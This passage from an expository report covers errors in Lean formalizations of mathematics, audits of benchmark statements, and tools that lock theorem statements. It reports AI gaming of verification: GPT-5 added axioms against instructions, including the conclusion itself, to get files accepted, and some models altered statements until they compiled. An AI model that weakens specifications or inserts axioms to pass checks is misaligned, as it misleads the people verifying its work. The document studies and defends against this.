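About four in five of the 63 correct answers therefore missed the intent. Most often this was because Aletheia had not been given the definitions on Bloom's site and had to guess which conventions the technical terms followed. For example, "convolution" can mean combining two functions by summing over pairs of numbers that add up to n, or over pairs that multiply to n. In other cases the website or Erdős's own text had omitted or miscopied something. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts then told the team that the paper's formulation was wrong.

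Feng and colleagues found that checking the mathematics took less time than finding out whether an answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. They had counted substantially more than 13 successes before this last investigation.

The four-in-five figure probably shouldn't be applied to other systems. Most of the intended problems were very hard, which raises the unintended share, as the previous section explained. Supplying the site's definitions might also have prevented many misreadings. The paper gives no evidence that Aletheia chose readings because they were easy, but a system that often guesses at a problem's meaning will be correct more often when its guess makes the problem easy.

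In a Lean forum thread begun by Asher (2026), *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, Joseph Myers said formalization could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would help less with deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto, one of the mathematicians on the project, replied that he had pushed for machine translation into Lean. The team had turned it down because of the effort needed to check that the statements were right.

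### When the model writes the specification too

In all these cases, people supplied the specification. A model that also writes the specification can go wrong in more ways, including by writing a condition that is always true. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, with a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Its postcondition is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. Its precondition, n ≥ 0, is always true because the type of n rules out negative numbers.

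This tautology is harmless, because a precondition that is always true excludes no inputs. A tautological postcondition is a problem, because any output satisfies it. If the function only had to return a result of at least 0, and its type already ruled out negative numbers, a function that always returned 7 would pass. One filter is to run the verifier on the postcondition with an arbitrary result in place of the program's output. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition is worthless. The filter would not catch "the output is in order" for a sorting program, since that condition is weak but not always true.

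Yang and colleagues built a system that avoids the problem by taking the program, precondition and postcondition as given. The model supplies only the intermediate claims that the verifier needs, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Experiments by Kim and colleagues illustrate that this separation works only if something enforces it.

Each of the 303 logic problems consists of premises and a conclusion in English. The model has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises (true), contradicts them (false) or does neither (uncertain). It writes the premises in Lean as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and tries to prove the conclusion or its negation from them. No library of definitions constrains the translation, so a model could add any axiom that made the proof easier.

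Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each write the translation and the proof together under three conditions, with three runs of each. In the baseline, the model could choose its answer. In the directed condition, the researchers told it to prove the conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false, but let it report failure. The "nudged" condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of an honest failure. Asking for both directions can expose an unfaithful translation, because a faithful translation of consistent premises can support at most one of them.

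Lean accepted 87–99% of the files, depending on the model and condition, but a file could compile without proving anything if the model wrote out the axioms and answered "uncertain". In the baseline, the models answered "uncertain" 27–43% of the time, and their true-or-false answers were correct 94–98% of the time. In the other two conditions, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases.

Most of the wrong answers also fit the finding that the models did not systematically game the task. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs and found the translation faithful in 95 of them. It found the translation unfaithful in 17 of 49 answers in the nudged condition and 12 of 75 in the other two combined, so the hint may have had some effect, though the numbers are small. On the 203 problems from one dataset, up to 11 problems per model and condition had accepted proofs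 in both directions. Most of these had contradictory premises, and at most four remained after the researchers removed the faulty problems. On the other 100 problems, the researchers traced 27 cases to unfaithful translation and 33 to quirks of the dataset.

These tests can miss a mistranslation that leads to the right answer. Kim and colleagues looked for wrong answers, for proofs in both directions, and, when a model translated and proved in separate steps, for changes between the two. An error that only makes a true conclusion easier to prove produces none of these signs. The researchers also sampled correct answers, but the judge was unreliable. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It reached "uncertain" in its reasoning but answered "true", and the judge did not notice the changed meaning.

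The clearest signs of seeking a gap are the axioms that GPT-5 added, against its instructions, when proving a translation it had already written. This happened on 88 problems, 73 of which also had runs without added axioms. On those 73, the runs with added axioms needed more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), so the additions look like a response to failed proofs. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the model could not go back and correct its translation. Some of the additions were fairly innocent, since 17 of the 105 that the researchers classified stated common knowledge that the English problem had left out.

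The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used for the Erdős problems would reject such additions, since it requires the original statement to be unchanged and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom rule would have to change for the logic problems, where the premises are themselves axioms.

The two models behaved differently on the problem where DeepSeek-R1 had noticed that its reading would make the theorem trivial. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting the place with the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, and answered "true". This was the expected answer, so it did not reveal the mistranslation. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to prove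 the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the file, but GPT-5 still reported "uncertain". A pipeline that checked only whether Lean accepted the file would have counted this illegitimate proof as a success.

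## Fixing and reading a theorem statement

In the logic experiments, GPT-5 could add a conclusion as an axiom because nobody had locked its translation. Software can rule out that kind of tampering, but somebody still has to read the locked statement and judge what it means. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could take over this job in general, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). That result covers all possible texts, however, and a single theorem statement is often only a few lines long. A reviewer can work through one in this order:

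1. Agree on the formal statement before the search starts, and record the versions of Lean and Mathlib.
2. After the search, check by machine that the statement and all its definitions are unchanged.
3. Read the variables and their types.
4. Read the hypotheses, looking for missing ones and for ones that nothing can satisfy.
5. Read the quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") in order.
6. Compare the conclusion with the question.
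7. Look up every definition that the statement uses, and the definitions behind those.

### Locking the statement

A theorem statement written in advance can still be wrong, but nobody can have adjusted it to fit the proof. The definitions it uses also need to be locked, because a submission could keep the theorem word for word and redefine one of its terms so that the theorem becomes trivial.

Comparator, the checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used for the Erdős problems, also guards against this. Developed by the organization behind Lean, it compiles a trusted copy of the statement and the untrusted submission in isolated sandboxes, and requires every declaration the statement depends on to be identical in both. It then replays the whole proof through the kernel, because a Lean file can contain an option that switches off the kernel's check during compilation. Adamczewski and Bloom also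 ran the prover and Comparator in separate containers, so a model could not have affected the check by altering its own copy of Mathlib.

A library update can change what a theorem statement means even if no one edits the statement. *Formal Conjectures* therefore publishes snapshots tied to particular versions of Lean. Its maintainers never change a published snapshot and put corrections in the next one, so readers can tell which wording a prover was given.

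If a problem asks for a value, the reviewer should specify the type of the answer too. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of a prover asked to complete "1 / 2 * 2 = ?". Both 0 and 1 are possible answers, because Lean infers the type of the numbers from both sides of the equation, and for natural numbers 1/2 rounds down to 0. Declaring the answer to be a rational number leaves only 1.

### Reading the parts in order

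Fermat's Last Theorem can serve as practice. One way to write it in Lean is:

`theorem flt (x y z n : ℕ) (h : 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z) (hn : 2 < n) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n`

The first pair of brackets introduces four variables of type ℕ, the natural numbers. The next two pairs contain the hypotheses, labelled h and hn, and the conclusion follows the final colon. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the theorem would be false without h, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. It would also be false without hn, since 3² + 4² = 5². The condition 0 < z is redundant but harmless, because two positive numbers cannot add up to 0. The conclusion uses no unusual definitions that a reader would need to look up.

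The order of quantifiers matters in Erdős problem 74, which GPT-6 Astra disproved in all six of its attempts. The question is whether, for every function f(n) that tends to infinity, however slowly, there is a graph with infinite chromatic number in which every subgraph on n points needs only two colours after the removal of at most f(n) lines. The graph may depend on f. If a translator swapped the quantifiers, a single graph would have to work for every f, and that version has a very short refutation. A graph with infinite chromatic number contains a closed loop with an odd number m of points, which needs three colours, and some functions that tend to infinity have f(m) = 0, so no lines can be removed from the loop.

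The real disproof took much more work and shows that for some slowly growing f, every graph that meets the condition has chromatic number at most 3. A reviewer should expect the quantifiers to switch, because the negation of "for every f there is a graph" begins "there is an f such that every graph".

Definitions take longer to read because their errors are hidden. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of x^i to be odd for every natural number i. But the coefficients beyond a polynomial's highest power are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem that had it as a hypothesis was vacuous.

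Another faulty definition concerned groups with polynomial growth. A group has this property if, for some fixed C and d, the number of elements that are products of at most n generators is at most C·nᵈ for every n ≥ 1. The Lean version also required this bound at n = 0. The count there is 1, because the identity needs no generators, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. This forced d to be 0, so the count could never exceed C and only finite groups qualified. The definition therefore excluded the integers under addition, which have linear growth.

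### Lean conventions that silently change meaning

Several errors of this kind come from conventions that differ from ordinary mathematical usage.

| Convention | Example | What a reader may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers include 0 | `∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n` is false | "Every n" covers n = 0 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 | `(2 - 3 : ℕ) = 0` | a − b = 0 holds whenever a ≤ b |
| Division by zero gives 0 | `(1 / 0 : ℝ) = 0` | The equation 1/x = 0 has the solution x = 0 |
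| Lean can fill in undeclared names | `(h : n < Limit)`, where only `limit` has a definition | `Limit` becomes an arbitrary number |
| A function's body extends as far to the right as possible | `fun n ↦ f n = 3` | The function sends n to the claim that f(n) = 3 |

The arithmetic conventions are deliberate. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0 and adds "the divisor is not zero" to the theorems that need it. This causes no contradiction, but a translator has to add the same condition by hand. For subtraction, the usual remedy is to work in the integers, where 2 − 3 is −1.

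Lean fills in undeclared names only when the `autoImplicit` setting is on, and Mathlib turns it off. When it is on, a misspelled name can become a new variable without an error message. The hypothesis in the table then means only that n is smaller than some number, which is true of every n.

A name declared far above a theorem can also make its statement wrong. Erdős problem 944 is whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with chromatic number k and a further property. An early Lean version took the graph's set of points, V, from a declaration higher up in the file, so V was arbitrary. A proof of "yes" would have needed a suitable graph on every V, including a V with one point, where no graph needs four colours. The repaired version requires only that some set V exists with a suitable graph on it.

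### The errors in 291 repaired statements

*Formal Conjectures* has repaired 291 misformalizations and sorted them by where the error arose. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version departs from it. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but omits something the translator needed. At the source level, the informal statement itself is not what its author intended.

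| Level | Type | Typical error | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | Wrong quantifier or connective, missing hypothesis | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic | Overlooking how Lean represents a type or operation | 103 |
| Translation | Syntactic | Overlooking how Lean parses an expression | 9 |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | Missing a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
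| Source | Reporting | Wording that changed as people copied it | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | A mistake in the original problem | 1 |

About 87% of the repairs were at the translation level. Knowing Lean's conventions would have helped with the 112 semantic and syntactic errors, but the largest group is ordinary mistranslations, which a reviewer finds by comparing the two texts clause by clause. The counts include only errors that somebody noticed. A Lean expert who doesn't know the field will find source errors harder to fix and probably harder to notice, so their true share may be larger.

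Erdős problem 1054 needed a syntactic repair. List the divisors of an integer m from 1 upwards and add them one at a time. If the running total ever equals n, then m is a candidate for n, and f(n) is the smallest candidate. For example, f(3) = 2, because the divisors of 2 are 1 and 2. One part of the problem asks whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, meaning that however large a bound one picks, f(n)/n exceeds it for infinitely many n. Without their type annotations, the faulty and repaired versions are:

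- `limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n = ⊤)`
- `limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n) = ⊤`

The symbol ⊤ stands for infinity. In the faulty version, "= ⊤" is inside the function, which therefore sends each n to the claim that f(n)/n is infinite. Lean accepts this because Mathlib also defines the limit superior of a sequence of claims, which is true if infinitely many of the claims are true. But f(n)/n is always finite, so every claim is false, and a prover could have answered "no" without proving anything about divisors.

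The first Lean version of Erdős problem 274 misstated the problem because of a library definition. The problem asks whether some group can be split into more than one coset, all of different sizes, without overlaps or gaps. A coset is a subgroup shifted by a fixed element. The Lean version applied Mathlib's `Partition` to subgroups. For sets, `Partition` means disjoint pieces whose union is the whole, but for subgroups it means that the pieces together generate the group and that each shares only the identity element with the subgroup the others generate.

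In the numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} overlap in 0 and leave out 1 and 5, but together they generate all six numbers, so they counted as a partition into pieces of different sizes under Mathlib's definition. That definition isn't wrong, but this problem needs a different one. The repaired version states the disjointness and union conditions explicitly. It is also about whether a suitable group exists, whereas the first version required one answer that held for all groups.

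In Problem 58 on his list, Ben Green asks whether two sets A and B of integers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, must have a composite sum a + b, with a from A and b from B. The question is implicitly about sufficiently large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer was "no". The repaired version requires N to be sufficiently large.

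The one mathematical error was in Erdős problem 728. The problem is to find a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n. If b = n, the two products are equal, so for any ε below 1 every sufficiently large a gives a solution. The repaired version restricts the problem to small ε and adds an upper bound, a + b < n + C′ log n. If b = n, a must then be less than C′ log n, so it cannot exceed εn once n is large.

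### Results checked against existing statements

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean statement of the conjecture, so nobody could have written the statement to suit the counterexample. A formal proof against that statement confirmed the counterexample. Alpöge's solution of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, was also confirmed using an existing statement. Reviewing that statement takes more reading, because the reviewer has to check what "complex structure" means in Lean.

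The Lean statement for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was written before the proof and followed the official prize problem, but many mathematicians had a narrower question in mind. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, offers four alternatives. In A and B, a smooth flow with no external force stays smooth forever, in infinite space and in periodically repeating space respectively. In C and D, some smooth initial flow and smooth external force lead to a breakdown in those same two settings. Since A concerns only flows without a force and C allows one, A and C could both be true.

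OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force drives it until its speed grows without bound. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts had left the force out when they wrote down the problem because they assumed it made no difference. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett called the force a loophole that the model had found and exploited. "Found" seems too strong, since OpenAI had assigned statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

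Mathematicians disagreed about how much the result settled. Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the prize problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, who had developed the force-based approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, thought including a force made complete sense because every known fluid is subject to some external force. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without the force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quoted Fefferman as "thrilled that the problem was solved." The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled and the prize evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

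The narrower question now has an answer too. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts widely expected a breakdown to be possible even without a force. On 20 November, he reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved this, with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalization. They took a different route, computing an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then proving that an exact solution lies nearby. A breakdown without a force is the stronger result, because zero counts as a smooth force. In infinite space it would prove C and refute A, whereas OpenAI's theorem does not settle A. Tao also wrote in September that solving such problems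 is only a proxy for understanding the mathematics, and no theorem statement can require such understanding.

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 conjectures from the previous section, also depends on statements fixed in advance. The research group Epoch AI took 50 of them from *Formal Conjectures*. AI translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each one. He knows the problems well, which helps him spot errors in the source and unstated conventions. Spotting Lean's own pitfalls takes different expertise. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledged that its team were not Lean experts, that the 18 translations might contain errors, and that it was looking for more reviewers.

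A solver may get credit for three of the 68 statements without solving the original problem. All three come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Because every benchmark task is to prove or disprove a statement, Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each value. Proving any of them would settle the problem. Disproving one would leave the other two values open but still count as resolving a conjecture. Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

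### How much a reviewer has to read

A reviewer may have little to read even when a proof is long. A reviewer of Fermat's Last Theorem reads one line and can skip the 13-million-line proof, which contains at least 29,500 intermediate theorems according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to a deep result that Lean's library lacked. That result appears only in the proof, so a reviewer of the statement can skip it.

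Other statements are short but rest on long chains of definitions. *Formal Conjectures* gives a conjecture by Robin Hartshorne as the claim that there are no indecomposable vector bundles of rank 2 on projective space of dimension 7 or more. The Lean version is only a few lines long, but the terms "vector bundle", "projective space", "rank" and "splitting" each rest on further definitions. A reviewer can usually trust that a well-used Mathlib definition is sound, and only has to check whether it is the right one for the problem. Newer definitions need closer reading, and *Formal Conjectures* has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that are not yet in Mathlib.

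Reading the definitions matters even more when there is no prose proof. In November 2026 Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, in what Tao described as an enormous proof written only in Lean. The hypothesis concerns where certain functions, called L-functions, equal zero, so a reviewer has to check how Lean defines those functions. Stating even the ordinary Riemann hypothesis in Lean takes care. Mathlib's version explicitly excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean still has to assign it a value, and writes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on as −2(n + 1), because n starts at 0.

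## How often formal statements are wrong

Published audits have found that anywhere from under 5% to 60% of Lean statements do not match the original text. Much of that variation comes from who wrote the statements and how strictly the auditors read them. The newest AI models seem to make far fewer errors on textbook mathematics, although the measurements so far give only lower bounds.

Auditors have most often checked ProofNet, which has 371 undergraduate exercises, and miniF2F, which has 488 problems from competitions and textbooks. People wrote the Lean statements in both. Poiroux (2024), in *ProofNet fix*, told the Lean community about errors he had noticed while using ProofNet in his experiments. *ReForm* (2025) reports expert labels for both benchmarks, and the 2026 paper *Ground False* combines provability checks in Lean with an AI judge and human review. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh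 (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the miniF2F statements by hand with the original problems. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, audited 50 statements they had written by hand, first reviewing them and then having AI models look for remaining mistakes.

Other audits cover statements written by AI. *From 67% to 97%* (Igor Rivin, 2026) tested the prover Aristotle on problems from an analysis book by Pólya and Szegő. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. In *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked 200 geometry problems that the paper's system had translated using Claude Opus 4.8.

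In the table, a statement "compiles" if Lean accepts it as well formed, whatever it means.

| Statements | Auditor | What counted as an error | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | Poiroux | Different meaning | Personal estimate | More than 25% |
| ProofNet and miniF2F | *ReForm* | Semantic error, according to experts | 859 in total | 38.5% and 16.4% |
| ProofNet | *Ground False* | False or otherwise unfaithful | 367 | 104 false, 100 more unfaithful (56%) |
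| Six other benchmarks | *Ground False* | Unfaithful | Varies | 4.8% to 60.0% |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Any discrepancy, including simplification | 488 | More than half; 16 unprovable |
| Five benchmarks in 13 versions | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Automatic warning | 10,318, with duplicates | 4,833 warnings, 398 certified |
| *Formal Conjectures* | *Formal Conjectures* | Unfaithful | 100 | At least 14 |
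| Theorems from the *Annals* | Browning and colleagues | Mistake left after human review | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| Aristotle, analysis problems | Rivin (own report) | Not the requested theorem | 823 | 32.7% |
| Aristotle, textbooks | Zhang and colleagues | Rejected by most of three reviewers | 53 that compile | 6 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 with tools, textbooks | Zhang and colleagues | Rejected by AI judges and most reviewers | 198 that compile | At least 54 (27%) |
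| Claude Opus 4.8, geometry | Shen and colleagues | Rejected by most experts, or refuted | 200 | 65 (33%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, textbooks | Zhang and colleagues | Error confirmed by AI reviewers | 214 that compile | At least 1 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, textbooks | Zhang and colleagues | Error confirmed by AI reviewers | 218 that compile | At least 3 (1.4%) |

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The estimated error rate for ProofNet rose from "more than 25%" to 56% in under two years, although most of the errors had been there from the start. Poiroux corrected statements by eye and said he might have missed some. The later audit was likely to find more because a prover can find false statements that look correct to a reader.

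For miniF2F, the two audits differ by a factor of at least three, and here the definition of an error probably matters more. Many competition problems require finding a value, while the Lean version gives the value and requires only a proof that it is correct. Ospanov and colleagues counted this as a discrepancy unless the English text also gave the value. A more lenient auditor could accept the same Lean statement, since it is true and concerns the right problem.

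Reviewers disagree even when they follow the same instructions. In one of the audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of the outputs. One disputed output contained the claim that a map between algebraic structures is injective, but not that it is a homomorphism, because the map's Lean type already guarantees this. Two of the three reviewers rejected the output and one accepted it.

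Strictness can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Ground False* applied one procedure to six benchmarks and found rates from 4.8% to 60.0%. It concludes that the care taken in compiling a benchmark matters most. But even careful work can leave mistakes. Browning and colleagues, who include mathematicians with experience of Lean, spent ten months on their 50 statements and reviewed each one in depth, yet the AI audit found mistakes in 11. They had also started with the theorems that were easiest to state, and 36 of the 50 had the lowest rating on their five-point scale of difficulty.

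In seven other cases, the AI audit traced the fault to the published paper, which had left out a needed assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem bounds a positive number above by an expression with the factor log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1. Browning and colleagues did not count these seven as their own mistakes. An auditor who compared only the final Lean statement with the printed theorem might have counted the corrected versions as unfaithful.

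Most of the 4,833 findings of Ammanamanchi and colleagues are only warnings. A typical one flags a division where the checker could not confirm that the divisor is nonzero. The warning is harmless if the statement guarantees a nonzero divisor in a form the checker can't detect. For ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks, an AI model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the warnings without dismissing any confirmed error. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and ProverBench has 370 for 325 problems.

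The 398 certified defects are better evidence, but 199 of them are ProverBench problems declared as axioms. A prover could exploit these by citing the axiom instead of proving anything, but they are not translation errors. The totals also count the same material repeatedly, which is why the paper cautions against reading them as error rates for the benchmarks. Seven of the 13 versions are forks of miniF2F, which has only 488 problems, yet they contribute 3,166 of the 10,318 problems in the audit. Two of the forks have identical counts in every category, so the audit probably counted the same defects twice.

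The checkers also certified eight defects and found three counterexamples in each of the two repaired versions of miniF2F that Ospanov and colleagues released. Ospanov and colleagues supply a formal proof for every repaired problem, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The two teams may have used different releases.

Counts of repairs are also hard to interpret. *Formal Conjectures* reports the 291 repairs described in the previous section, while Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes for the same collection as of 2 October 2026. The two counts probably follow different rules.

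### False statements and easy ones

A valid proof rules out that a statement is false, so the relevant error rate for proved statements excludes the false ones. Removing the 104 false statements from ProofNet leaves 263, of which 100 are unfaithful. If a prover proved every true statement in the benchmark, 38% of the statements it proved would therefore not express the intended meaning. The share could be higher for a weaker prover if unfaithful statements tend to be easier to prove.

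The same calculation gives a much better result for the sample from *Formal Conjectures*. Of the 14 unfaithful statements, four are unprovable as written, and seven differ slightly from the original but are at least as hard. Three are weaker than intended, and at most two of those have a trivial shortcut. The chance that a proved statement from this set is easier than intended is therefore far lower than the 14% error rate suggests. However, the sample contains no open problems. Half of it is solved research problems, and most of the rest is simple lemmas for testing definitions, so the rate for open conjectures could be quite different.

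Strong provers have now solved most of the problems in some benchmarks, so few of the formal statements can be false. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from a university competition. Moalla and colleagues solved 670, which they describe as every solvable one, and *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 669. By 2 October 2026, users had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements. These results do not limit how many statements are too weak, because provers can solve weak statements too.

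### Statements written by AI systems

Rivin found that Aristotle produced a complete, verified proof for 97.6% of the problems but had formalized only 67.3% of them correctly. At least 30% of the problems therefore ended with a valid proof and a wrong or missing theorem. One problem was to show that the weights 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a balance, can weigh every positive integer in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that a way exists but left out the claim that it is unique.

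This is one researcher's own report, and it promotes his formalization service, which he says is 97.4% accurate. Two of his three examples are unfinished: Aristotle proved supporting lemmas but never stated the main theorem. A reader would notice a missing main theorem more easily than a missing uniqueness claim.

Zhang and colleagues found a lower error rate for the same prover: most reviewers rejected 6 of its 53 compiling statements. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 11% and 33%. The two evaluations used different problems and different judging standards.

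Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of letting a model see Lean's error messages and try again. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and two AI judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but the number that compiled and failed the judges' check rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises a statement until it compiles can change what the statement means. In one case, an agent with all the tools translated a condition about every loop in a region into a formula that never used the loop, so the condition was always true.

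The same pressure can hide mistakes in the source. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the system's handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, a student's mistake kept the Lean version from compiling, so the system corrected the mistake. One example was a missing transpose that made two matrices impossible to multiply. Error rates measured on established theorems may therefore be too optimistic for someone checking whether a new claim is true.

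Geometry is difficult to translate because much of the meaning is in the diagram. The experts working with Shen and colleagues rejected 43 of the 200 translations, and a prover then refuted 22 of the 157 they had accepted, which gives the 65 errors in the table. One translation of "ABCD is a parallelogram" allowed all four points to lie on a line. The prover also proved 145 of the 200 statements, including 17 that the experts had rejected, so at least 12% of its proofs were of the wrong theorem.

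Zhang and colleagues also tested two models released after Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) on the textbook statements. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled 94% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 96% of the time. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 25 and 29 of these translations, respectively, but a closer review by two newer models found only 1 and 3 real errors. The review attributed the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both.

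These counts are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, the newer reviewers miss about one in six errors that people would confirm, and one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 itself. With the older GPT-5.2 agent, the judges accepted roughly one unfaithful statement in ten. If the same were true here, both models would have error rates below about 2%, though with only four errors this estimate is very rough. For comparison, in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), only 1,142 of 3,752 labelled machine translations were faithful.

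The improvement may not carry over to research mathematics. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen the statements in training, and none of these audits covers research-level statements written by the late-2026 models.

### How errors change prover scores

A false statement lowers a prover's score because no prover can prove it. ProofNet has 104 false statements out of 367, so no prover can prove more than 72% of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified defects from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and ran two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The gain is small because most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these provers. A stronger prover, Goedel-V2, solved 9 of the 16 miniF2F problems that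 had been unprovable before Ospanov and colleagues repaired them.

A statement that is too weak raises the prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that provers do worse on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, because it restores requirements that the original dropped. Goedel-V2's results on the validation half of miniF2F show both effects. "Repaired" here means the milder of the two corrected versions, which still includes the answer when a problem asks for one.

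| Problems in the original version | Number | Solved before repair | Solved after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Simplified | 48 | 38 | 35 |
| Excessively simplified | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| All others | 157 | 135 | 135 |
| Total | 244 | 204 | 190 |

The prover gained one problem and lost 15, so its score fell from 84% to 78%. The simplified problems had inflated the score much more than the unprovable ones had lowered it. On the test half, the score fell from 82% to 74%, a net loss of 19 problems. The simplified and unprovable problems account for only 2 of these, so other edits or luck must explain the rest.

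Whether the score rises or falls on the repaired benchmark also depends on which proofs count. Ospanov and colleagues had one model translate the English problems into Lean and a second model prove the translations. With the best pair of models on the test half, the share of problems with a verified proof fell from 77.5% on the original benchmark to 74.2% on the repaired one. But when they did not count proofs of excessively simplified problems, the share rose from 49.2% to 69.7%. More than a third of the verified proofs on the original benchmark were of much easier problems than the ones intended. Part of the rise probably comes from corrections that Ospanov and colleagues also made to the English texts, which gave the first model better material to translate.

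Errors in the benchmark also distort the scores of translation systems. A common way to score a translation is to test whether it is equivalent to the benchmark's own Lean statement. If that statement is wrong, the test rejects a faithful translation and accepts one that repeats the mistake. According to *Ground False*, this makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

If a sample contains few errors, readers can work out how much they could affect a prover's score. Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean scored 68% on the 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*. The four unprovable statements limit any prover to 96%, and at most three of Claude's successes could have come from statements that were too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that papers often don't specify which fork of miniF2F they used, so readers cannot make this rough correction.

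## Testing a theorem statement with a prover

Provers often expose a faulty statement by proving it too easily. Whoever writes a statement can run the same kind of proof search before anyone relies on it. Most of the tests take little effort, and the first few need only the formal statement, not the text it came from.

False and vacuous statements need different tests. Searching for a counterexample won't expose a vacuous statement, because its hypotheses contradict each other and no case satisfies them all. A false statement has consistent hypotheses, so checking them for a contradiction won't reveal the error.

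### Searching for a counterexample

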